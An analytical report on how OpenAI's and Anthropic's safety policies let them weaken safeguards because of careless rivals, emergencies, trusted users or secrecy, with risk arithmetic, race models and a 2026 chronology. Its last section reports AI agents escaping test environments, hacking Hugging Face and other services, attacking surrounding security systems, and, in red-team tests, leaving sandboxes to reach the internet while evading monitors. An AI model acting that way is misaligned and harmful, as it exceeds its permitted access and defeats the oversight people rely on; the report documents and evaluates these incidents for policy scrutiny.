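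The Frontier Governance Framework did not replace the older document, which OpenAI still treats as the foundation, and it refers readers there for details of who approves a deployment. It does add a promise that OpenAI will publish material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. That promise would not clearly cover an adjustment made under the competitor clause, because the adjustment would not change the text of the Frontier Governance Framework.

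### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI argues that a careless rival raises the danger to everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. It presents its competitor clause as a way to reinforce responsible practices across the industry, and says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom.

Two critics thought the clause would encourage such a race. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions and that none of its safety promises was fixed. Neither critic, as quoted, mentions the four conditions. The article quotes only the sentence on the trigger and omits the next sentence of OpenAI's announcement, which contains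 the conditions.

The conditions answer part of the criticism. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, so it could not use the clause to become the most careless developer. But it could come close, and so could every other developer with a similar clause. One reckless laboratory might then lead the whole industry to weaken its safeguards to just above that laboratory's level.

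Two developers could also each weaken their safeguards in response to the other. Suppose one has better filters and the other has better protection against theft. Each could decide that the other lacks comparable safeguards, lower its own, and still claim to be more protective by the measure it prefers. OpenAI could have prevented this by promising to keep every protection its rival has and add at least one more, with an independent body checking the comparison, but it promises only to share information.

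Having some clause of this kind is reasonable. Safeguards can obstruct legitimate researchers, and a filter that no longer prevents any harm may not justify obstructing them. Publicly accusing a rival of carelessness might also shame it into improving, but only if the accusation names the rival, which OpenAI has not promised to do.

OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for common standards addresses the same problem more directly. InfoCom reports that under such standards, companies could keep building more capable models without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. No company would need to lower its safeguards to keep up. But OpenAI left open how the standards would be enforced and what role governments might play. The standards would help with a Chinese rival only if China took part.

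### Other developers

OpenAI says it based its criteria for choosing which dangers to track partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it with existing tools. OpenAI excludes frontier AI from those tools and gives 2021 as an example of a cutoff date. Otherwise, each dangerous model a rival released would weaken the test, because the harms that model made possible would soon stop counting as new.

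The table compares OpenAI's provisions with Anthropic's current one. It omits Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon because their current wording remains to be checked, not because they are known to lack a competitor clause. All five signed the Seoul commitments, which have no exception for cases where a rival is careless.

| Provision | Date of text | Trigger | Decision-maker | Public notice | Minimum safeguards |
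|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's competitor clause | 15 April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Chief executive or designee; the board may reverse the decision | OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment, with no deadline | More protective than the rival's |
| OpenAI's ordinary safeguard review | 15 April 2025 | Other developers have deployed models that crossed a threshold | Same | No duty to disclose how rivals affected the decision | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
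| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | No competitor trigger | Same for deployment decisions | Material changes to the document within 30 days | Enough to keep the remaining risk acceptable |
| Anthropic's marginal-risk rule | 8 July 2026 | Absolute risk is high across the industry, and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Comparison with rivals in the Risk Report | None in the rule itself; separate company plans keep ASL-3 protections for some models |

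## Emergency, trusted-user and secrecy provisions

Some provisions in safety policies concern governments more than commercial rivals. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its safeguards in an extreme emergency. It dropped that wording a year later, but can still exempt trusted users from some filters and keep national-security information out of its published reports.

### The emergency clause of 2023

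The emergency clause appears among the rules for updating version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic expected most updates to be small, but in an extreme emergency it "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely if it was not stopped. The example also required AI to be helpful in the defence.

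A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would not fit this example, because the danger has to come from reckless AI development, not the war. A crash programme by the Chinese military to build an AI system it could not control might fit. But the example was not exhaustive, and Anthropic gave no test for recognising other emergencies.

Under a competitor clause, a developer argues that its own models add little to an existing danger. Here Anthropic would have argued that AI could help avert the danger, which is harder to show. For example, removing the biology filters from the public version of Claude would not help stop a Chinese training run, but training a stronger model for cyber defence before its safeguards were ready might.

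Anthropic attached two conditions. It would act only in consultation with "governmental authorities", and it would publicly present the compelling case for its decision "to the extent possible". The conditions did not require the authorities' consent or specify which government Anthropic would consult. In a war with China, it would presumably be the US government. If the case rested on secret intelligence, the public might hear very little of it.

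Anthropic set no time limit on loosening the safeguards and did not promise to restore them afterwards. Ordinary updates needed the board's approval and had to appear in the policy before they took effect. The emergency clause is under the same heading, so the same steps probably applied, but Anthropic did not say so explicitly.

Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, no longer contained the emergency clause. Anthropic had replaced it with the footnote about careless competitors in the provision on policy changes. The changelog does not list the removal.

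The footnote replaced only part of the clause. It lowered the trigger from a likely and imminent global catastrophe to a "serious risk for the world", and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government before acting. But the footnote covered only dangerous AI development by others, so it would not have applied to an emergency such as a crippling cyberattack on the American power grid, which the older clause might have covered.

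Version 3.4 has no emergency clause either, and neither does OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The lack of a clause does not make Anthropic's current policy stricter in an emergency. Anthropic can still amend the policy or depart from its safeguards temporarily, and since 2024 it has no longer promised to consult a government first or make a public case for the emergency.

### Users who get fewer safeguards

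Anthropic has provided for trusted users since version 1.0, its first policy. That version allowed it to give a small group of vetted users access to dangerous capabilities if they had a legitimate and beneficial purpose that could not be separated from those capabilities. Its example was cancer researchers who needed a model's knowledge of potentially harmful biology. The users' organisations had to commit to strong security, and Anthropic had to be able to grant the access safely and with sufficient oversight.

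Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy dropped the requirement that the purpose be inseparable from the danger. Anthropic instead committed to setting criteria for sharing a model with reduced safeguards, and to showing that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". It suggested vetting users, securing their access, monitoring their activity, keeping logs and preparing for incidents.

The policy does not include the criteria. The closest thing is the October 2024 vetting plan, which Anthropic described as non-binding.

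A defence ministry could qualify, since no version excludes one. A military laboratory testing vaccines against a known pathogen would be a strong candidate even under version 1.0. A request from the whole ministry would be harder to assess, because some staff might work on defence against biological weapons and others on attack. Anthropic would have to decide which of these uses was beneficial, and none of the three versions defines "beneficial".

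The replacement controls could be a bigger obstacle than the vetting. A ministry might refuse to let a private company read its prompts or keep its logs, especially on a classified network. Anthropic could then accept the ministry's own security clearances, guards and record-keeping as equivalent, since the controls Anthropic listed were only suggestions. These measures might be reasonable protection against a rogue employee, but Anthropic would not learn from them what the ministry itself was doing with the model.

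Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to document how a model deployed on someone else's network would meet the ASL-3 standards there. However, the requirement to show that attackers could not consistently get dangerous help applied only to "generally accessible systems", so a version of the model reserved for a ministry could have been exempt from it.

Version 3.4 reduces the trusted-user provision to a single phrase, listing "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" among the ASL-3 protections Anthropic will maintain. Anthropic gives no criteria and does not repeat the requirement of equivalent assurance, although it promises to keep its measures at least as robust over time. Because the exemptions are part of the protections, Anthropic could grant one to a ministry without amending the policy or citing an emergency.

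Most of the military would have limited use for an exemption, because these classifiers guard against help with chemical and biological weapons.

Hacking is a field where a military would have more use for an unrestricted model. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI sorts cyber capability into three tiers:

- Tier 1 covers help equivalent to public resources, and some material assistance with known methods of attack.
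- Tier 2 covers substantial help to small organisations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
- Tier 3 covers models that can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

These tiers rank models and do not determine which customers may use them. OpenAI tailors its safeguards to a model's capability and how it is deployed, so it could justify lighter filters for a small group of vetted users if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. But the framework does not set criteria for choosing those users, list replacement controls or mention defence ministries. Any rules on who gets the less restricted cyber tools would have to be in another document.

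### What Anthropic may keep secret

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, which version 3.4 permits for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, among other reasons. Legal compliance includes national-security restrictions, export controls and contractual obligations to third parties. Anthropic could therefore agree to secrecy in a defence contract and then cite that contract as its reason for a redaction, which gives it some control over its own duty of disclosure.

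Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a brief justification for each, but warns that these will often be "very high-level". A reader might learn only that Anthropic removed a passage for national-security reasons.

Other people see more of the report than the public does:

| Audience | What Anthropic shares | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A redacted report | Anthropic chooses the redactions and may explain them only in general terms |
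| All regular-clearance employees | A minimally redacted report | Anthropic may withhold highly sensitive material |
| At least 200 employees | The unredacted report | No stated exception for classified information |
| Outside reviewers, if there is a review | Every section, though it may divide them among several reviewers | Redactions needed to obey the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights |
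| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report and internal feedback on it | None stated |

The commitment to the 200 employees would be awkward to keep if a report contained classified information. Anthropic would presumably have to find 200 people with the right government clearance or leave the information out of the report, in which case there would be no redaction to disclose. The policy does not address this problem.

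Outside review is required only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with Anthropic's conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a less capable model would not require a review, even if the redactions concerned military work. The Trust could request one, but that review could be private.

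Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary citing the Financial Times, reported on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part was the threshold for automated AI research, the compulsory outside review would now apply to any significantly redacted report on the model.

Reviewers could tell the public a fair amount without revealing secrets. Anthropic asks them to assess whether its redactions are justified and whether any redacted material is relevant to their disagreements with the report. They may not disclose confidential information, including national-security matters, but may otherwise criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review. However, a reviewer without clearance could hardly assess a classified passage that the law prevented Anthropic from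 sharing.

The review may also come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but does not yet require this.

If Anthropic exempted a defence ministry from its classifiers under a secret contract, the public would still see Anthropic's overall risk assessment, unless the company redacted that too. They would probably learn that something was missing, but they might never learn which ministry had the exemption, which filters no longer applied or what the ministry wanted the model for.

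### Whether classified models are covered

None of Anthropic's policies contains a rule specifically for models built for classified use, but the older versions seem to cover such models. Version 1.0 applied safety levels according to a model's capabilities, whoever the customer was. It also required Anthropic's contracts to hold distribution partners to the same or similar safety measures, so that responsible scaling would extend to "all applications of our technology".

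Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made no exception to its capability tests for government customers. If Anthropic trained a model further or deployed it in a limited way without ever releasing it to the public, the company expected to share the evaluation details with "a relevant U.S. Government entity" instead of publishing a summary. For a model built for the Pentagon, that entity could in principle have been the Pentagon itself.

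The same version required Anthropic to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2. The governance commitments in version 3.4 no longer include this duty.

Version 3.4 is less clear about whether Anthropic must test a classified model at all. Anthropic requires capability and alignment evaluations for each model that a Risk Report must cover. These are all "publicly deployed" models, and "internally deployed" models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. A model supplied only to a defence ministry does not clearly fit either category. The separate risk analyses that Anthropic publishes between reports use the same two categories, so they would not resolve the uncertainty.

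This looks more like an oversight than a deliberate exemption. Anthropic may include other models voluntarily, and parts of the policy would still apply to a classified one. For example, the Responsible Scaling Officer would review a major contract, and the plan to maintain ASL-3 protections is not limited to public models. If the ministry's model were a modified copy of a public one, the report on the original would cover many of its capabilities. But that report might not show how the model behaved after Anthropic removed some of its refusals, and removing them could be the main reason for making a separate version.

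Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields in which rapid progress could upset the global balance of power, and Anthropic names weapons development as one of them. For now, however, its evaluations for this threshold cover only AI research, where it expects its models to be strongest and progress to be easier to measure. Anthropic could therefore test a model that greatly accelerated missile design without detecting that the model met the threshold's general description.

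The wording of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fits classified models better. It applies to covered models deployed "externally", and a defence ministry is clearly outside the company. The framework has no exception for classified use, but OpenAI does not explain how it would report on a model whose existence was secret.

OpenAI also acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it plans to work with national-security bodies on how to assess nuclear risk. A full test of that risk, even for an ordinary public model, would therefore depend on a government's cooperation, and the government might not allow OpenAI to publish the result.

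## Whether unsafe rivals justify weaker safeguards

The competitor clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic rest on the idea that a developer's safeguards achieve less when its rivals have none. This holds for some safeguards but hardly at all for others, depending on the danger each one addresses. Anthropic also argues that a careful developer does more good by continuing to compete than by dropping out. That claim does not depend on how much risk the developer adds to what its rivals already pose, and it needs its own evidence.

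### The case against pausing alone

Karnofsky (2026) makes the fullest case for conditional safeguards in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He led the drafting of Anthropic's third policy but wrote the post in a personal capacity. He also has a stake in the company. Before joining Anthropic, he disclosed in the essay *We're Not Ready* that he was married to its president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

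If one developer paused alone, it might barely delay dangerous models and, as Anthropic argued when it revised its policy, could let careless developers take the lead. The careful developer would also lose revenue, staff, influence and access to the most advanced models for its research. According to GovAI, one reason Anthropic gives in its policy for not falling behind is that it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

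Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company alone could even make matters worse. Some companies close behind the leaders would see it as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race. He also thinks an offer of a draw is most credible when it comes from the leader, so a developer that wants a regulated slowdown has more influence while it is ahead.

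A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubts it would, because he expects the evidence of danger to stay ambiguous for a long time, a period he calls the "grey zone". A developer that paused then might look alarmist and be less credible when better evidence arrived.

Karnofsky also says that, because of the old promise to pause, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models had not crossed the higher thresholds. If the company had found that a model crossed one, it might have had to stop for years while it built defences against state-backed thieves. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, however.

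This is a good case against promising in advance to stop alone. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is similarly cautious. According to the post, if only Western developers stopped large training runs and the production of new computing hardware continued, the effect on catastrophic risk would be less clear than that of a global pause.

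The existence of unsafe rivals is a much weaker reason for removing filters. Karnofsky considers protection against the best-resourced states unachievable without something like a pause, but he counts Anthropic's biology filters as a partial success, and the company built them without stopping development. Leaving such filters on gives a rival little advantage.

Karnofsky accepts that it could be right for one company to pause alone in some future circumstances, but he does not trust himself to specify them in advance. He also predicted that a policy like this would not lead any frontier company to pause for long on its own. OpenAI has since said that it paused training and that this hurt its competitive position, though the pause followed security incidents.

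### How much risk a relaxation adds

Some invented numbers show how much a rival's carelessness matters. Suppose a rival's models carry a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. A developer's own models carry a 0.5 per cent chance with full safeguards and a 2 per cent chance with weaker ones. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is one minus the chance that both developers avoid it:

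- with full safeguards, 1 − (0.90 × 0.995) = 10.45%
- with weaker safeguards, 1 − (0.90 × 0.98) = 11.8%

Relaxing the safeguards adds 1.35 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. It would have added 1.5 points without the rival, so the rival's recklessness excuses only a tenth of the added risk, which represents the cases in which the rival would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

More generally, if the rival's risk is *r* and the developer's own risk rises from *a* to *b*, the total rises by (1 − *r*)(*b* − *a*). Even if the rival had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would still rise by 0.75 percentage points, half the increase in the developer's own risk. In the earlier example, the developer could truthfully say that total risk had risen by about an eighth, but it would have quadrupled the risk from its own models.

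The calculation changes if attackers can substitute one model for another. Suppose the whole 1.5 points comes from people seeking help with a weapon whom the filters currently block. If the rival has released an equally capable model without filters, these people can use that model instead, and the 10 per cent already includes the harm they would do. Removing the filters then adds almost nothing to the total. If nine in ten of these attackers would have switched, the total rises by 0.135 points, from 10.45 to 10.585 per cent.

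A developer can easily overestimate how many attackers would switch to a rival's less protected model. That model may be worse at the dangerous task, unavailable in the attacker's country or too demanding to run. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

| Threat | What a careless rival changes | Increase in the example |
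|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | They may be able to use the rival's model instead | Near zero if that model is available and equally capable; otherwise up to 1.35 points |
| Theft of the model's weights | The thief may already have an equal model, or an easier target | Near zero if so; otherwise 1.35 points or more |
| A misaligned model that escapes control | Almost nothing | About 1.35 points |

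The substitution argument does not apply to a misaligned model, because one developer's model can escape whether or not another's does. Theft is more complicated because, in a war between the United States and China, the most likely thief of an American model would be the Chinese state. If that model were better than anything in China, stealing it would give the careless rival a more dangerous system and might raise the rival's own 10 per cent risk. A careless rival would then be a reason for stronger security.

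The marginal-risk argument therefore supports removing misuse filters when an equivalent model without filters is available. It gives little support for weakening controls on a misaligned model, and it supports weaker security only if a would-be thief could easily get an equally good model elsewhere.

### What staying at the frontier would have to achieve

Karnofsky's point about influence is that staying in the race may reduce the risk from other developers. It belongs in the calculation as a separate term:

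change in total risk = risk added by weaker safeguards − risk avoided by staying at the frontier

In the example with independent risks, the developer breaks even when its continued presence lowers the rival's risk by about 1.4 percentage points, from 10 per cent to 8.6 per cent. If nine in ten attackers would have switched anyway, a reduction of about 0.14 percentage points is enough.

The benefit would be that large only if three conditions held. First, full safeguards would have to be the reason the developer falls behind the frontier, which is plausible for a long pause but much less so for a biology filter. Second, the developer's presence at the frontier would have to make the rival safer, for instance through research that the rival adopts or regulation that binds it. Third, these gains would have to outweigh the harm from any faster AI development that the developer's presence causes.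 A developer that keeps up by dropping its precautions also has fewer good practices to pass on.

In a war, a developer would find it especially hard to show that it could influence its rival. American regulation would not bind a Chinese military laboratory. The laboratory could read published safety research, but it might not trust or use it. The benefit of weaker safeguards would have to come from something else, such as better defences or reaching a decisive capability first.

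*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If the developer in the example accepted a 10 per cent risk from its own models, it would have to cut the rival's risk from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent to break even.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why developers might cut safety even though a disaster would hurt them all. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

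A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, which is how two countries at war might see it. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, meaning that capability can vary by twice as much as safety:

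| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

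Knowing rivals' capabilities can also be harmful. In the model, if every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level according to the size of its lead. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 results in a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows the leader to take every precaution. An intelligence report that a Chinese laboratory was close behind would therefore make the leader less safe. Anthropic's current policy is similar in that one of its duties to delay applies only while the company has a clear lead.

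The model shows why a developer might weaken its safeguards, but not whether it should. It also cannot be used to calculate marginal risk, because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The teams choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other later. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development, which fits a pause better than a filter on a finished product.

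### Models and experiments from 2025 and 2026

Restraint looks more achievable when developers can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. They share a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. If the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, and if the danger is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

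Karnofsky claims that rivals would exploit a pause. They would if they thought the danger was low, but a rival that feared a disaster might slow down too. The firms in the model agree on how dangerous the technology is, whereas in Karnofsky's grey zone nobody can prove how dangerous it is.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a hidden lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict the 2013 result that knowledge is dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues gave the teams in their model no chance to observe a rival's restraint and return it. Competitor clauses operate over time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to them, and it implies that wartime secrecy would make restraint harder. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop, and they end up in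 a war of attrition when they cannot monitor each other well.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much one developer can reduce the risk of catastrophe by acting alone. It models three equally dangerous laboratories that together have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if they race. Gan takes that figure from another group's scenario and treats it as illustrative. In the model, the risk falls to 57 per cent if one laboratory almost stops its capability research, and to 6 per cent if a common rule holds all three to the same low level.

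A lone slowdown achieves only 27 per cent of what the common rule does, but it lowers the risk considerably, mostly because the laboratory that slows down adds much less danger. Its rivals also slow down somewhat, though with a smaller commercial prize they would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. Gan also finds that laboratories race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. A developer that stays in the race to share its safety research might lose part of the benefit in the same way.

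None of this settles the argument about staying at the frontier, because Karnofsky's case depends on some developers being more careful than others. The laboratories in Gan's model are equally careful, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives both players the same fixed rate of learning about safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses another two-player model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

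*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

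People were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were falling behind or after their opponent had chosen it. These findings are exploratory, and the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game had no shared catastrophe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models played the game, reports that their strategies were more extreme than people's.

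### How one relaxation can lead to another

Competitor clauses could likewise cause one unsafe choice to lead to another. Suppose three careful developers each carry a 0.5 per cent risk and a fourth, careless one carries 10 per cent. If the risks are independent, the total is 11.3 per cent. Each careful developer then cites the careless one and lets its own risk rise to 2 per cent. The total rises to 12.7 per cent after the first does so, 14.0 after the second and 15.3 after the third. Each developer could describe its own 1.3 percentage points as a small addition, but together they add about 4.

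A mistake about the fourth developer would be worse. Suppose its safeguards are as good as everyone else's, so the total risk starts at 2.0 per cent. The first developer relies on a faulty intelligence report and weakens its filters. The second and third then weaken theirs too, and they don't need to believe the report because they can point to the first developer's poorly guarded model. The total risk reaches 6.4 per cent, more than three times the original.

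The substitution argument is stronger for the second developer to relax its safeguards than for the first. When the first relaxed, attackers had no unguarded model to turn to, so the relaxation added its full risk. By the time the second acts, attackers have such a model, and the developer's claim that it adds little misuse risk may be correct. Correcting the original mistake would not necessarily bring the safeguards back, because none of the four conditions in OpenAI's clause requires the company to restore them when a rival improves.

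A change in wording might spread similarly. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new reporting requirements.

### Checks that could stop the chain

Public notice would help most with mistakes, provided that it named the rival. METR's early proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, went further by requiring a developer that carried on because of reckless rivals to tell its employees, board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now considers that language too strong for the grey zone. He also expects that if a company invoked such a clause today, nobody would be alarmed and other developers would learn that they could drop commitments that became inconvenient. A notice could therefore lead other developers to relax their safeguards too, unless it included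 evidence that others could check.

Requiring proof about the rival would be a stronger check, but the proof is hard to get. Karnofsky uses this difficulty to argue that developers should not promise to pause whenever they lack evidence about rivals. The difficulty is also a reason not to relax a safeguard on suspicion. A developer that does not know what its rivals are doing risks either falling behind or relaxing safeguards unnecessarily, and in wartime it would probably fear falling behind more.

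Board approval brings in people who did not propose the change. This helps because, as GovAI points out, a company with a strict policy and an escape clause has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it is not. But a board that relies on management's figures may still underestimate that risk. It would learn more by also asking what the total risk would be if every competitor made the same decision, since the danger in the example comes from the risks adding up.

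A promise to match safer rivals pushes a company toward stronger safeguards. Karnofsky hopes companies will compete on the quality of their published risk assessments and safety plans, and GovAI thinks Anthropic's matching pledge could encourage improvement across the industry. But the pledge has a cost limit, so an expensive safeguard at one company might never spread to others.

A fixed minimum would stop the chain even if the other checks failed. Anthropic's plan to maintain its ASL-3 protections is close to a fixed minimum, but OpenAI's minimum changes with the careless rival's safeguards.

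## How developers acted under competition in 2025 and 2026

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause by mid-November 2026. That year OpenAI twice paused training of its strongest models without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. Each time, it justified resuming by citing repairs to its own safeguards.

### No known use of a competitor clause

Public acknowledgement is one of the four conditions in OpenAI's clause, so any open use of it should have produced an announcement. The obvious occasion was Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical. Caution had already slowed the company's work. In August, it wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But when OpenAI explained on 1 September why Astra was nearly ready for release, it argued from the model's own safeguards and did not mention anyone else's.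 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, also begins with the protections it had strengthened. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine items between 7 October and 9 November. None of the titles mentions an adjustment in response to a rival, though a title would not necessarily reveal one.

This is weak evidence that OpenAI would refuse to use the clause. The clause applies only if a rival has an equally dangerous system with worse safeguards. OpenAI did not claim that any rival had one, so it may have had no occasion to use the clause. OpenAI could also have considered rivals in its ordinary safeguard review, which it does not have to disclose.

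Anthropic's footnote 17, which let it lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, was in force from October 2024 to February 2026. Anthropic is not known to have used it, and activated its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Its July 2026 policy still said that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic is unlikely to have written that if it had already relaxed a safeguard for that reason. It has changed its commitments because of concern about careless rivals, but there is no public sign that this concern has changed how it protects any particular model.

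### Marginal risk in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026. It does not appear to have based a decision on marginal risk in either report, although the evidence is indirect. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic rated none of the four dangers in the August report above "low". A company that considers the absolute risk from its models low has little need to argue that other developers' models are worse.

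The main claims in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are about its own models, for example that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. This is consistent with Anthropic not relying on marginal risk. In February, Anthropic included a section on the benefits of its operating as a frontier AI company. That section would be required if Anthropic relied on marginal risk, but it does not show that Anthropic did so, because the company has to weigh benefits against risks in every report.

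The "low" ratings therefore matter for procedure as well as safety. A decision based largely on marginal risk requires approval by the board and the Trust, and an overoptimistic rating would let Anthropic skip that approval, even unintentionally.

METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of the risk as very low. METR saw some unpublished material for that review. It had less information for its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,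 summarises the result as METR questioning the method but agreeing that the risk was low.

Anthropic does disclose unwelcome findings. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who was at first sceptical of the company's risk reports, wrote that the August report contained alarming information the company did not have to publish. One example was an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retrospectively raised its estimate of that risk.

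OpenAI's clause requires it to "rigorously confirm" that a rival lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI would struggle to judge Anthropic's filters from outside, since Anthropic itself overlooked the gap in them for so long.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI held back four pieces of work between July and November 2026. Three involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards.

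| What OpenAI held back | Trigger | Duration | What continued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and signs of Critical hacking ability in Astra | Two weeks | Some research, under tighter controls | Ended |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two events | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests | Restarted |
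| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access in September | 11 days | Security tests in which AI agents tried to break out | Resumed on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Open-ended | Work on other GPT-6.1 models | Still on hold on 18 November |

The first pause came after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused its largest training run, which Forkast, a trade news site, described as the first time a frontier laboratory had done so over safety concerns.

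When OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. This is roughly how an if-then commitment should work, and OpenAI acted while the test results were still ambiguous.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after that announcement. By then it had some evidence of improvement. In a simulated test, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to get round its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier model. These were OpenAI's own tests, and it also decided whether the results were good enough.

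The September pause was wider because it also covered internal use of frontier models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it found no easy way for the agents to escape without its monitors detecting them.

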